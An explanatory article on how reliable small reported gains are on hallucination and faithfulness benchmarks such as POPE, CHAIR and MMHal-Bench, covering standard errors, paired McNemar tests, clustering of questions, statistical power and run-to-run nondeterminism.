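# Statistical reliability of small improvements on hallucination and faithfulness benchmarks

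## What hallucination benchmarks measure and how gains are reported

Language models and vision-language models (which take images and text as input and produce text) sometimes produce output that is false or that is not supported by the image, document or facts it should rest on. Researchers call this hallucination. Examples include a caption that mentions a bench when the photograph shows none, and an invented date in a biography. A related term, faithfulness, refers to how well the image or text given to the model supports its output.

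A summary can be faithful to its article without being true, as when it repeats an error in the article. Adding a correct fact that the article doesn't contain makes a summary unfaithful, and this counts as a hallucination because a summary should rest on its article. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the meaning of "hallucination" widened. The term first meant text that was nonsensical or departed from its source. With general-purpose models, it came to cover conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text and with established knowledge. Research on images has mostly dealt with object hallucination, where a model names an object that is not in the picture, which is easier to count.

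Many papers propose ways to reduce hallucination, and many of them rely on gains of one to three points on a few benchmarks. The meaning of such a gain depends on how the score is produced.

### POPE: yes/no questions about objects

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) comes from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), by Li, Du and colleagues. They took 500 photographs from COCO, a collection whose annotators marked, in principle, every instance of 80 everyday object types. For each photograph they wrote six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Three are about objects the annotators marked, so the right answer is "Yes", and the other three are about absent objects.

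POPE has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version samples them from all objects not labeled in the image. The popular version uses the three most frequent objects in the dataset that the image lacks. The adversarial version uses the absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones present, such as a mouse when the image shows a keyboard. The two harder versions target a known weakness. For most of the models Li and colleagues examined, about half of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most common object types in COCO.

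Each version holds 3,000 questions, half with the answer "Yes" and half with the answer "No". The "Yes" questions are the same 1,500 in all three versions, as Neuhaus and Hein (2025) note in *RePOPE*, a re-annotation that also found many of the labels wrong. Their tables give raw counts, which make the usual metrics easy to follow. Here are two models on the adversarial version, with the original labels:

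| | PaliGemma2-10B | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Object present, answer "Yes" (true positive) | 1,177 | 1,335 |
| Object absent, answer "Yes" (false positive) | 77 | 258 |
| Object absent, answer "No" (true negative) | 1,423 | 1,242 |
| Object present, answer "No" (false negative) | 323 | 165 |
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| Precision | 93.9% | 83.8% |
| Recall | 78.5% | 89.0% |
| F1 | 85.5% | 86.3% |
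| Yes-rate | 41.8% | 53.1% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. Precision is the share of its "Yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects really present that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. The yes-rate is simply how often the model answers "Yes".

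Only the false positives are hallucinations. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral has more than three times as many of them as PaliGemma2-10B, but its F1 is higher because it misses fewer real objects. Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main metric. F1 gives no direct credit for a correct "No", so a model can score passably without ever giving one. In their results, MultiModal-GPT answered "Yes" to every adversarial question and got 50% accuracy with an F1 of 66.7%.

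The name POPE also covers several different tests. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an extended set that adds two image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, for a total of 27,000 questions. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results only on the 3,000 questions of the popular version, and equates higher accuracy on them with fewer hallucinations. This is only partly right, because accuracy also rises when a model misses fewer objects that are in the image.

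### CHAIR: objects named in a caption

CHAIR is older and works on free text. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. A program goes through a caption, reduces each word to the singular and uses a list of synonyms to map it to one of the 80 COCO objects ("player" becomes "person"). It then compares the result with the objects known to be in the picture. That reference list combines COCO's object labels with the objects mentioned in human-written captions, because either source alone leaves out things that are there and so inflates the count of errors. Two figures come out:

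CHAIR-S = captions that name at least one absent object / all captions

CHAIR-I = absent objects named / all objects named

In one of their examples, a model captioned a photograph of a woman on the phone "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The caption names three COCO objects: person, cell phone and bench. The photograph has no bench, so one of the three objects is wrong and CHAIR-I is 0.33. CHAIR-S is 1.00 because the only caption contains an error. A second model wrote the same thing without the bench and scored zero on both metrics. Across the two captions together, CHAIR-S is 1/2 and CHAIR-I is 1/5, because the second caption adds two correct objects to the denominator.

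The metric does not count errors involving anything outside the 80 object types, or wrong colours, counts and positions. A model can also lower its score by naming fewer objects, so caption length matters a good deal. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (Jeong, Choi and Yu, 2026) guards against this by reporting an F1 that combines object precision (one minus CHAIR-I) with the share of real objects that the captions mention. As is typical of current practice, it uses 500 COCO photographs, instructs the model to describe the image in detail, and limits each caption to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

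### AMBER, MMHal-Bench and HallusionBench

*AMBER* (2023), by Wang, Wang and colleagues, uses 1,004 newly annotated images for both a description task with a CHAIR-style score and yes/no questions about the existence, attributes and relations of objects. The overall AMBER Score is the average of F1 on the questions and 100 minus CHAIR on the descriptions. AMBER calculates precision and recall with "No" as the positive answer, whereas POPE uses "Yes". High recall on AMBER therefore means that a model rejects false suggestions, while on POPE it means that a model finds objects.

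MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions, twelve in each of eight types such as counting, comparison and spatial relations. A language model judge rates each response from 0 to 6 using a list of the image's contents and a human reference answer, but not the image itself. Ratings below 3 count as hallucinations. Each answer changes the hallucination rate by slightly more than one percentage point. Jeong and colleagues report that their method cut the rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 51.04% to 48.96%, which is a change from 49 hallucinated answers to 47.

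*HallusionBench* (2023), by Guan, Liu and colleagues, contains 346 images and 1,129 yes/no questions. People edited 181 of the images so that the right answer to a question changes with the picture. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4 grades the answers, and Guan and colleagues average three rounds of grading because the grades varied even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness.

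### Benchmarks for text

Question-answering benchmarks compare a model's answer with a reference answer by checking for an exact match, counting shared words, or using a judge. String matching takes little compute but can penalize correct answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "It was Paris, in France", the reply is correct but fails an exact match. Its word-overlap recall is perfect, but only one of its five words appears in the reference, so its F1 is 0.33. Benchmark designers also have to decide how to score "I don't know". A model that declines more often makes fewer false statements and usually gives fewer right answers too, much as a model on POPE can avoid false positives by saying "No" more often.

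A summary has no single right wording, so the scorer compares it with the source document. One common procedure splits the summary into claims and uses a second model to check whether the document supports each one. The score can be the share of claims that are unsupported or the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim, which is the same choice as between CHAIR-I and CHAIR-S.

### Decoding, and scores for detectors

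All of these scores depend on how the model chooses its words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. If a model puts 70% on "Yes" and 30% on "No", greedy decoding yields "Yes" every time, while sampling yields "No" in about three runs out of ten. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and selects the most probable sequence among them.

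Papers differ in whether they run the baseline, the unmodified model, with greedy decoding or sampling. Two papers that tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B reached opposite results. VCD is an early form of contrastive decoding, a technique that subtracts the token scores of a deliberately degraded run (in VCD, a run on a distorted image) from those of a normal run. In *SHIELD*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sample from both the baseline and VCD, and find that VCD improves CHAIR-S by lowering it from 48.8 to 46.8. Jeong and colleagues run the baseline greedily and let VCD sample, as its inventors did, and find that VCD raises CHAIR-S from 52.6 to 59.0. Both papers used 500 COCO photographs, the same instruction and the same token limit. Decoding is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy, since the greedy baseline in one paper is worse than the sampled baseline in the other. The choice of photographs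 and the software may also differ.

Some papers try to detect hallucinations rather than prevent them. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE for this, along with 9,000 similar questions on another image collection. A detector gives each output a suspicion score, and papers usually summarize its performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct output, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

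A signal that is better at detecting hallucinations may not be better at reducing them. Jeong and colleagues compared two signals read from the internal states of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one based on probabilities and the other on ranks. The probability signal had the higher AUROC, 0.718 against 0.679. But when each signal was used to steer the model's decoding, 50.0% of captions contained a hallucination with the probability signal, compared with 44.8% with the rank signal.

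### A gain of about one point

SHIELD, a good example of a modern result, requires no retraining. It strengthens the parts of the image representation that match a draft caption, subtracts the features that the image encoder produces even for pure noise, and then applies contrastive decoding against an image altered to mislead the encoder. Some of its gains are large. For example, it lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S score from 48.8 to 36.6, which means 61 fewer captions with an error out of 500. For newer models, Huang and colleagues report results only on the adversarial version of POPE, where the gains are small.

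| Model | Accuracy | F1 | False "Yes" | Missed objects | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 85.3 → 86.1 | 84.5 → 85.4 | 143 → 137 | 298 → 280 | 45% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 85.6 → 86.8 | 85.1 → 86.0 | 166 → 112 | 266 → 284 | 47% → 44% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 86.2 → 87.4 | 85.8 → 86.6 | 165 → 99 | 249 → 279 | 47% → 44% |

Huang and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for POPE, but no yes-rates, confidence intervals or repeated runs. Because the test has exactly 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects, accuracy and F1 are enough to calculate the yes-rate and the number of each type of error. For the unmodified Qwen3-VL, 86.2% accuracy means 414 errors in 3,000 answers. Putting FP + FN = 414 and F1 = 0.858 into the formula for F1 gives about 1,251 true positives, so the model missed about 249 objects and gave about 165 false "Yes" answers. Each count is uncertain by about ten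 because the published figures are rounded.

The three accuracy gains are similar in size but come from different changes in the models' answers. With SHIELD, Qwen3-VL gives about 65 fewer false "Yes" answers but misses about 30 more real objects, a net gain of 36 questions. It answers "No" more often, which may reflect better perception, more caution or both. On Qwen2-VL, the number of false "Yes" answers changes by less than the rounding error. Most of the gain comes from recognizing objects the model used to miss, which is a real improvement but hardly a reduction in hallucination.

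The gap between methods can be even smaller. On the older Qwen-VL, SHIELD scores 84.3% on the same adversarial questions and VCD scores 84.2%, a difference of about three answers.

A difference of 36 answers in 3,000, like the one on Qwen3-VL, could come from something other than fewer hallucinations. One possible source is the choice of photographs. Li and colleagues drew their 500 at random, and another draw would have given every method a different score.

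## Error from the choice of test questions

A benchmark score uses a single batch of photographs to estimate how often a model hallucinates on photographs in general, or at least on photographs like those in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The quantity of interest is the model's average over that population. The population is hypothetical for most benchmarks, but POPE takes its images from COCO, a real collection that comes close to being such a population.

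Testing every method on the same 500 photographs doesn't remove the luck in which photographs were chosen, because a method may happen to suit these 500 and do no better than its rival on the next 500. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true/false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about five points, so a two-point gap is very little evidence that one model is better. Wang allows an exception where only the particular questions matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions, but that exception doesn't apply to POPE.

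### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has probability p of correctly answering a question drawn from the population, and each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average of this score is p. Its variance, the mean squared distance from the average, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of right answers to n independent questions has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

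SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

When n is large, the measured score follows a bell curve around the true score and lands within 1.96 standard errors of it 95% of the time. The measured score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is therefore a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true score for 95% of all possible draws of questions.

For a POPE accuracy of 87% on 3,000 questions, the standard error is 0.61 points and the interval is ±1.2 points. The interval is ±4.4 points for a CHAIR-S of 50% on 500 captions, and ±10 points for a hallucination rate of 50% on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench. Intervals are wider when an experiment uses only part of a benchmark. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), which edits images to see how models respond, uses 300 POPE questions, so its interval at 87% accuracy is ±3.8 points. Because the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions,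 halving it takes four times as many.

The difference between two scores includes the error in both. If two methods answered separate sets of 3,000 questions and scored 87% and 88%, the variances of their scores would add up, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.85 percentage points. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good, would be about 0.24. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this gain would be far from significant.

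### Paired comparison

In practice both methods answer the same questions, and this helps a great deal. A blurry photograph or a half-hidden object tends to defeat both methods, and the shared difficulty cancels out when one subtracts the scores question by question. Miller writes the variance of the difference as

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), reflects how far the two methods succeed and fail on the same questions.

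In a hypothetical example, a baseline scores 87% on one version of POPE. A new method correctly answers 105 questions that the baseline got wrong but misses 75 that the baseline got right, which raises accuracy to 88%.

| | New method right | New method wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 2,535 | 75 |
| Baseline wrong | 105 | 285 |

On 2,820 questions the two methods do equally well, so these questions give no hint as to which is better. If the methods really were equally good, each of the other 180 questions would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. In 180 tosses, one expects 90 heads with a standard deviation of 6.7, and 105 is 2.24 standard deviations above that. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses the square of this number:

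χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (105 − 75)² / 180 = 5.0

b is the number of answers fixed and c is the number broken. Comparing 5.0 with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.025, and calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives about 0.03. Pairing cuts the standard error from 0.85 to 0.45 points, so the 95% interval for the gain is 0.1 to 1.9 points.

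The p-value depends on the number of disagreements as well as on the gain. A method that fixed 300 answers and broke 270 would also gain 1.0 point, but with a p-value of 0.21. One that fixed 35 and broke 5 would have the same gain, with a p-value far below 0.001.

Accuracy figures alone therefore often can't show whether a gain is significant. For instance, Qwen3-VL gave about 36 more correct answers in 3,000 with SHIELD. It gave about 66 fewer false "Yes" answers but missed about 30 more objects, so SHIELD must have fixed at least 66 answers and broken at least 30. If it changed no others, p is about 0.0002. At the other extreme, SHIELD might have fixed all 414 of the original errors and introduced 378 new ones, in which case p would be 0.20. The truth is probably much closer to the first case, because a modified model tends to fail on the same questions as the original. Checking this would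 require the answers to individual questions, but Huang and colleagues report only totals.

Sometimes the totals alone can rule out significance. Under the exact two-sided test, a net gain of fewer than six answers can never reach p < 0.05, even if the method breaks no correct answers. With no breaks, five fixes give p = 0.06 and six give p = 0.03. The three-answer gap between SHIELD and VCD on Qwen-VL therefore cannot be significant, whichever answers changed. Neither can the fall from 49 to 47 hallucinated answers that Jeong and colleagues report on MMHal-Bench, for which p is at least 0.5. A method must lower the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by at least 6.25 points to pass this test.

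Small gains can still be real. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied a one-sided version of McNemar's test to compressed or sped-up language models. For a model with 50% accuracy whose answers flip between right and wrong on 10% of questions, they calculate that ignoring the pairing of answers to the same question overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. With the paired test, they found strong evidence (p of about 0.00002) of a drop of only 0.79 points across several datasets.

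In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons of this kind from public records of individual answers. The typical share of answers that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical net change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Singh also calculated how many questions are needed to show that two models are within two points of each other. Pairing reduced this number by a factor of 4.2 overall.

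Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the accuracies. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On POPE, that standard error would be 0.61 points at 87% accuracy, so a gain would need to be about 1.2 points to be significant. The rule is probably too strict for comparing two decoding methods on one model, because they should usually disagree less often than the different models on which the rule is based.

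### Questions that share a photograph

All of this assumes that the questions are independent, but POPE's aren't, because it asks six questions about each photograph. If a method improves the model's representation of a photograph, several answers about it may improve together, and the six questions then carry less information than six questions about different photographs.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which such grouping inflates the variance:

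design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Grouping does not increase the error when ρ is zero, but when ρ is one, six questions about the same photograph provide no more information than one question.

For a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the per-question differences, scored +1 for a fix, −1 for a break and 0 for no change. If this correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, and POPE's 3,000 questions are equivalent to 2,000 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.5, from 0.45 to 0.55 points, and the p-value in the example rises from 0.025 to about 0.07. The p-value exceeds 0.05 for any correlation above about 0.06.

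The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and estimates from other benchmarks vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated a correlation of 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that makes many variants of each problem by changing names and numbers. The correlation was typically about 0.037 for SWE-bench Verified, where the groups are software repositories. With these values, the POPE example would give p-values of 0.30 and 0.04. However, both correlations are for a single model's scores, and correlations in the difference between two methods' scores may be smaller.

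The correlation on POPE could even be negative. A method that makes a model answer "No" more often about a particular photograph will tend to fix its answers about absent objects and break its answers about present ones. Those changes offset each other within the photograph, which makes the overall accuracy steadier than the simple formula implies. The remedy in either case is to calculate the standard error from the data, using each photograph's total gain or loss as the unit. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which do this, and shows how much they can matter:

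| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

These standard errors are for single scores, not for differences between scores. The DROP figures mean that an analyst who ignored which questions share a passage would overestimate the test's effective size by a factor of about nine.

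Qiu found that confidence intervals can be too narrow when they ignore grouping among questions. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points with 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases, and in the second case the nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

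Papers often average results from the random, popular and adversarial versions of POPE, which together produce 9,000 answers. All three versions use the same 500 photographs and the same 1,500 questions about objects that are present, so the 9,000 questions are not independent. Under greedy decoding, a model gives the same answers to those 1,500 questions in all three versions.

The repetition is visible in published results. *ONLY* (2025) proposes a change to one layer of the model during decoding. With this change, recall on both the random and the popular version is 88.27% for LLaVA-1.5 and 86.13% for InstructBLIP. Recall depends only on the "Yes" questions, which are identical in the two versions, so equal recall is expected if the model repeated its answers. The unmodified LLaVA-1.5 has a recall of 85.00% on one version and 86.27% on the other. This difference of 19 answers probably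 comes from sampling.

Counting these answers three times can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose that the 105 fixes and 75 breaks in the example all fall on "Yes" questions. The pooled results would then contain 315 fixes and 225 breaks, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.0001. Only 180 of those 540 disagreements are distinct, so the correct p-value is still 0.025, before any allowance for shared photographs.

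If the questions about absent objects all differ between versions, and results for different questions about the same photograph have a correlation of 0.1, the 9,000 pooled answers give the same precision as 2,500 independent questions, compared with 2,000 for a single version. The extended POPE has the same problem within each image collection.

CHAIR-S avoids the issue because each photograph has one caption, but CHAIR-I doesn't, since a faulty caption may name several absent objects. The bootstrap gives a sensible interval for CHAIR-I. It involves drawing 500 photographs from the test at random, allowing repeats, recalculating the score, and repeating the process thousands of times to measure the spread of the scores. Each draw has to take whole captions rather than single objects.

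### Power and the minimum detectable effect

A significance test can miss a real improvement. Its power is the probability that it detects a true improvement of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true improvement that the test detects with a stated probability, usually 80%.

The formula follows from the standard error. To be significant, a measured gain has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain were exactly that size, the measured gain would fall short half the time, so power would be 50%. Raising power to 80% requires a true gain another 0.84 standard errors higher. For a paired comparison in which the methods disagree on a share d of n questions, this gives

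minimum detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d / n).

In the POPE example, d is 180/3,000, or 6%, so the minimum detectable effect is 1.25 points if the questions are independent and 1.53 points with the design effect of 1.5. A true gain of 1.0 point would reach significance in about 61% of draws with independent questions and about 45% with clustering. An 80% chance of detecting that gain would take about 4,700 independent questions, or about 7,100 POPE questions on nearly 1,200 photographs.

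The other benchmarks are much less able to detect small improvements. The table uses the example's disagreement rate for POPE and assumes a rate of 20% for the other two.

| Test | Items | Score | 95% interval for one score | Assumed disagreement | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, one version | 3,000 | 87% | ±1.2 | 6% | 1.25 points |
| CHAIR-S | 500 | 50% | ±4.4 | 20% | 5.6 points |
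| MMHal-Bench | 96 | 50% | ±10.0 | 20% | 12.8 points |

By this standard, SHIELD's 12.2-point reduction in LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S is easily large enough to detect, but the two-point improvement that Huang and colleagues found for VCD is much too small to detect reliably with 500 captions.

Miller gives a more general formula that also includes the randomness of a model's answers, which repeated runs can reduce. In one example, with plausible but invented variances, a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference. Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, which is a reasonable minimum for detecting a difference of that size. Detecting a one-point difference under the same assumptions would take about 8,700.

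Low power also inflates the gains that reach significance. Suppose the true gain in the POPE example is half a point. A measured gain must be at least 0.88 points to be significant, so only about one test in five would give a significant result. The significant gains would average about 1.1 points, more than twice the true gain. If researchers mostly publish significant gains, the published gains will be too large on average, even when every method gives a small real improvement.

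In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warned about this exaggeration and looked for signs of low power in language research. They collected claimed improvements on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 14 papers and compared the average gain on each test with the minimum detectable effect against the best model at the time.

| GLUE test | Size | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain |
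|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

The first three tests were too small for the gains researchers claimed on them, and Card and colleagues suggested expanding or retiring such tests. They estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons had adequate power. The estimate is rough because most of the papers gave no significance test, so Card and colleagues had to predict how often the two models in each comparison would disagree, based on other models. POPE is larger than MRPC and SST-2, but the gains in dispute on it are about the same size.

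### When the bell curve fails

The ±1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees a bell curve only as the number of questions grows. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each type of interval contained that accuracy. The nominal 95% interval from the ±1.96 rule contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

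The failure is most obvious near 0% and 100%. If a model hallucinates on none of MMHal-Bench's twelve counting questions, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error, which implies certainty that the model never hallucinates when counting. The Wilson interval, an alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 24%. Showing that an error is rare takes far more questions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts without a failure.

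For scores near 50% on all 96 MMHal-Bench questions, the choice of interval hardly matters. At 50%, the Wilson interval is ±9.8 points and the usual interval is ±10. The choice matters more for subcategories and comparisons, since Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual intervals were also too narrow for paired and clustered data on small tests. They prefer Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad prior over the possible accuracies and update it with the results.

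Bowyer and colleagues also point out that the formula for the standard error of a proportion doesn't apply to F1, POPE's main metric, because F1 is a ratio of counts rather than an average over questions. Their Bayesian approach starts from the counts of true and false positives and negatives, draws many sets of plausible underlying rates, and calculates F1 for each. The middle 95% of these values forms the interval. Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works well with thousands. On POPE, the clustering and the repeated questions are a much larger source of error than the theorem's normal approximation.

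### Evidence from other benchmarks

Researchers sometimes save money by running only a small part of a benchmark. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used recorded answers from hundreds of models to test how well such subsets preserve the ranking on the full benchmark. They looked for the smallest accuracy gap at which a subset ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time.

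With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with about 12,000 questions, no selection method could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart. For models two points apart, the best method ranked them correctly at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Distinguishing models with similar scores often took 250 questions, and at that size a random subset did about as well as a carefully chosen one. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 21% of pairs were no more than two points apart, too close for most subsets of even 1,000 questions to rank reliably.

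Getting the order right 80% of the time is a lenient standard. In the POPE example, a true gain of 0.38 points would have the right sign in 80% of draws, while the minimum detectable effect for a significance test is 1.25 points. Yauney and colleagues also treat the full benchmark's ranking as the truth, though the full benchmark is itself a sample.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) examines tests in which a judge rates answers from 0 to 5. The smallest statistically significant difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the test, while the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28 points. The significance thresholds include error from the judge as well as from the choice of questions. Requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference would raise them by about 40%.

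Readers usually lack the information to check such claims. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with the individual answers from the tests it relied on. In a broader audit of 628 papers, Anand found that 46% to 67% reported any kind of uncertainty, depending on how the papers were coded. Fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Papers also generally neglect statistical power, but Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) include an analysis of minimum detectable effects for MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks.

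## Variation between training and decoding runs

A score can also change when researchers repeat an experiment on the same test questions. Software generates random choices from a starting number called a seed, and papers often report an average over several seeds without explaining what the seeds controlled. During training, the seed sets the initial values of new parameters and the order of the training examples. If the model samples its output, the seed determines which tokens it draws. When researchers assemble a test, the seed can determine which images they include. Running several seeds of one kind doesn't measure the variation from the others.

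*Look Twice Before You Answer* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses seeds to pick images. It introduces MemVR, a method that feeds the image's representation back into a middle layer of the model when the model is uncertain. For CHAIR, the paper describes drawing three sets of COCO photographs with different seeds and calculating the mean and standard deviation of the results. This standard deviation measures error from the choice of test items, and three sets of 500 photographs are about as informative as one set of 1,500. However, the paper's tables give no standard deviations for CHAIR. Every CHAIR-S figure is a multiple of 0.2, as expected from a single set of 500 captions, whereas an average over three sets would round to such a multiple only about a third of the time.

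The tables also give different scores for the same methods. The unmodified LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIR-S of 50.0 in the main results and 47.6 in an appendix, while MemVR has 46.6 in both, so MemVR's gain is 3.4 points in the first table and 1.0 in the second. VCD is 1.4 points better than the baseline in one table and 7.4 points worse in the other. A difference in how the baseline and VCD were run is a more likely explanation than new photographs, which would probably have changed MemVR's score as well.

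### Which methods are exposed to which variation

A decoding method such as SHIELD does not change the model's weights, so it has no training seed. Fine-tuning results can vary with the seed, so a single trained model may perform better or worse than the method typically does.

| Method | Training run | Token sampling | Hardware and batching | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding method, greedy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
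| Decoding method, sampled | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, greedy evaluation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, sampled evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some methods introduce randomness of their own. VCD adds random noise to the image, so its output can change between runs even if it always chooses the most probable token.

### Greedy decoding on different hardware

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs on repeated runs, although in theory the output should always be the same. A graphics processor (GPU) rounds as it adds up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition can depend on the chip and on how many requests it handles at once. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice to 256 therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Differences like this can reverse the order of two tokens with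 nearly equal scores.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy in bfloat16 varied by up to 9% on AIME'24, a test of 30 competition mathematics problems. Output lengths varied by up to 9,000 tokens. The outputs of reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, diverged on nearly every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

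Using 32-bit numbers greatly reduces the problem. Another remedy is to fix the order of addition regardless of batch size, but one implementation of this slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and still gives different results on different kinds of GPU.

Rounding differences should affect POPE much less than AIME'24, because each POPE answer is a single word. They can change that word only when "Yes" and "No" are almost tied, and no long chain of later tokens depends on it. CHAIR captions are more sensitive, since one different word early on can alter the rest of the description.

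### Repeated decoding of the same model

The closest example of published gains disappearing under repeated runs comes from a reanalysis of mathematical reasoning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran each of nine models 20 times on three mathematics tests, changing only the sampling seed. They report a standard deviation in accuracy of 5 to 15 points. Accuracy varied most on AIME'24 and on AMC'23, which has 40 problems.

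The 15-point figure at the top of that range makes more sense as the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs than as a standard deviation. If the draws for different problems are independent, token sampling varies the score most when every answer has a 50% chance of being correct. The standard deviation on n problems is then 0.5/√n, or 9.1 points for 30 problems. A 15-point gap between runs would still be very large compared with most claimed improvements.

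Several of the models were built by further training one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The gains from these methods all fell within the range of scores the original model reached over repeated runs. This comparison alone is a weak test, because averaging many runs can reveal a real gain smaller than the range of single runs. But Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-evaluated the methods under standard conditions and found little or no statistically significant gain from reinforcement learning on distilled models (models trained on a stronger model's outputs). Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions, gave more dependable gains.

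The original evaluations used from one to 64 runs, at several sampling temperatures. Hardware differences across five computing clusters also changed one model's AIME'24 accuracy by up to 8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. *ReasonBENCH*, a suite for repeated evaluation, describes single runs as still typical in reasoning research.

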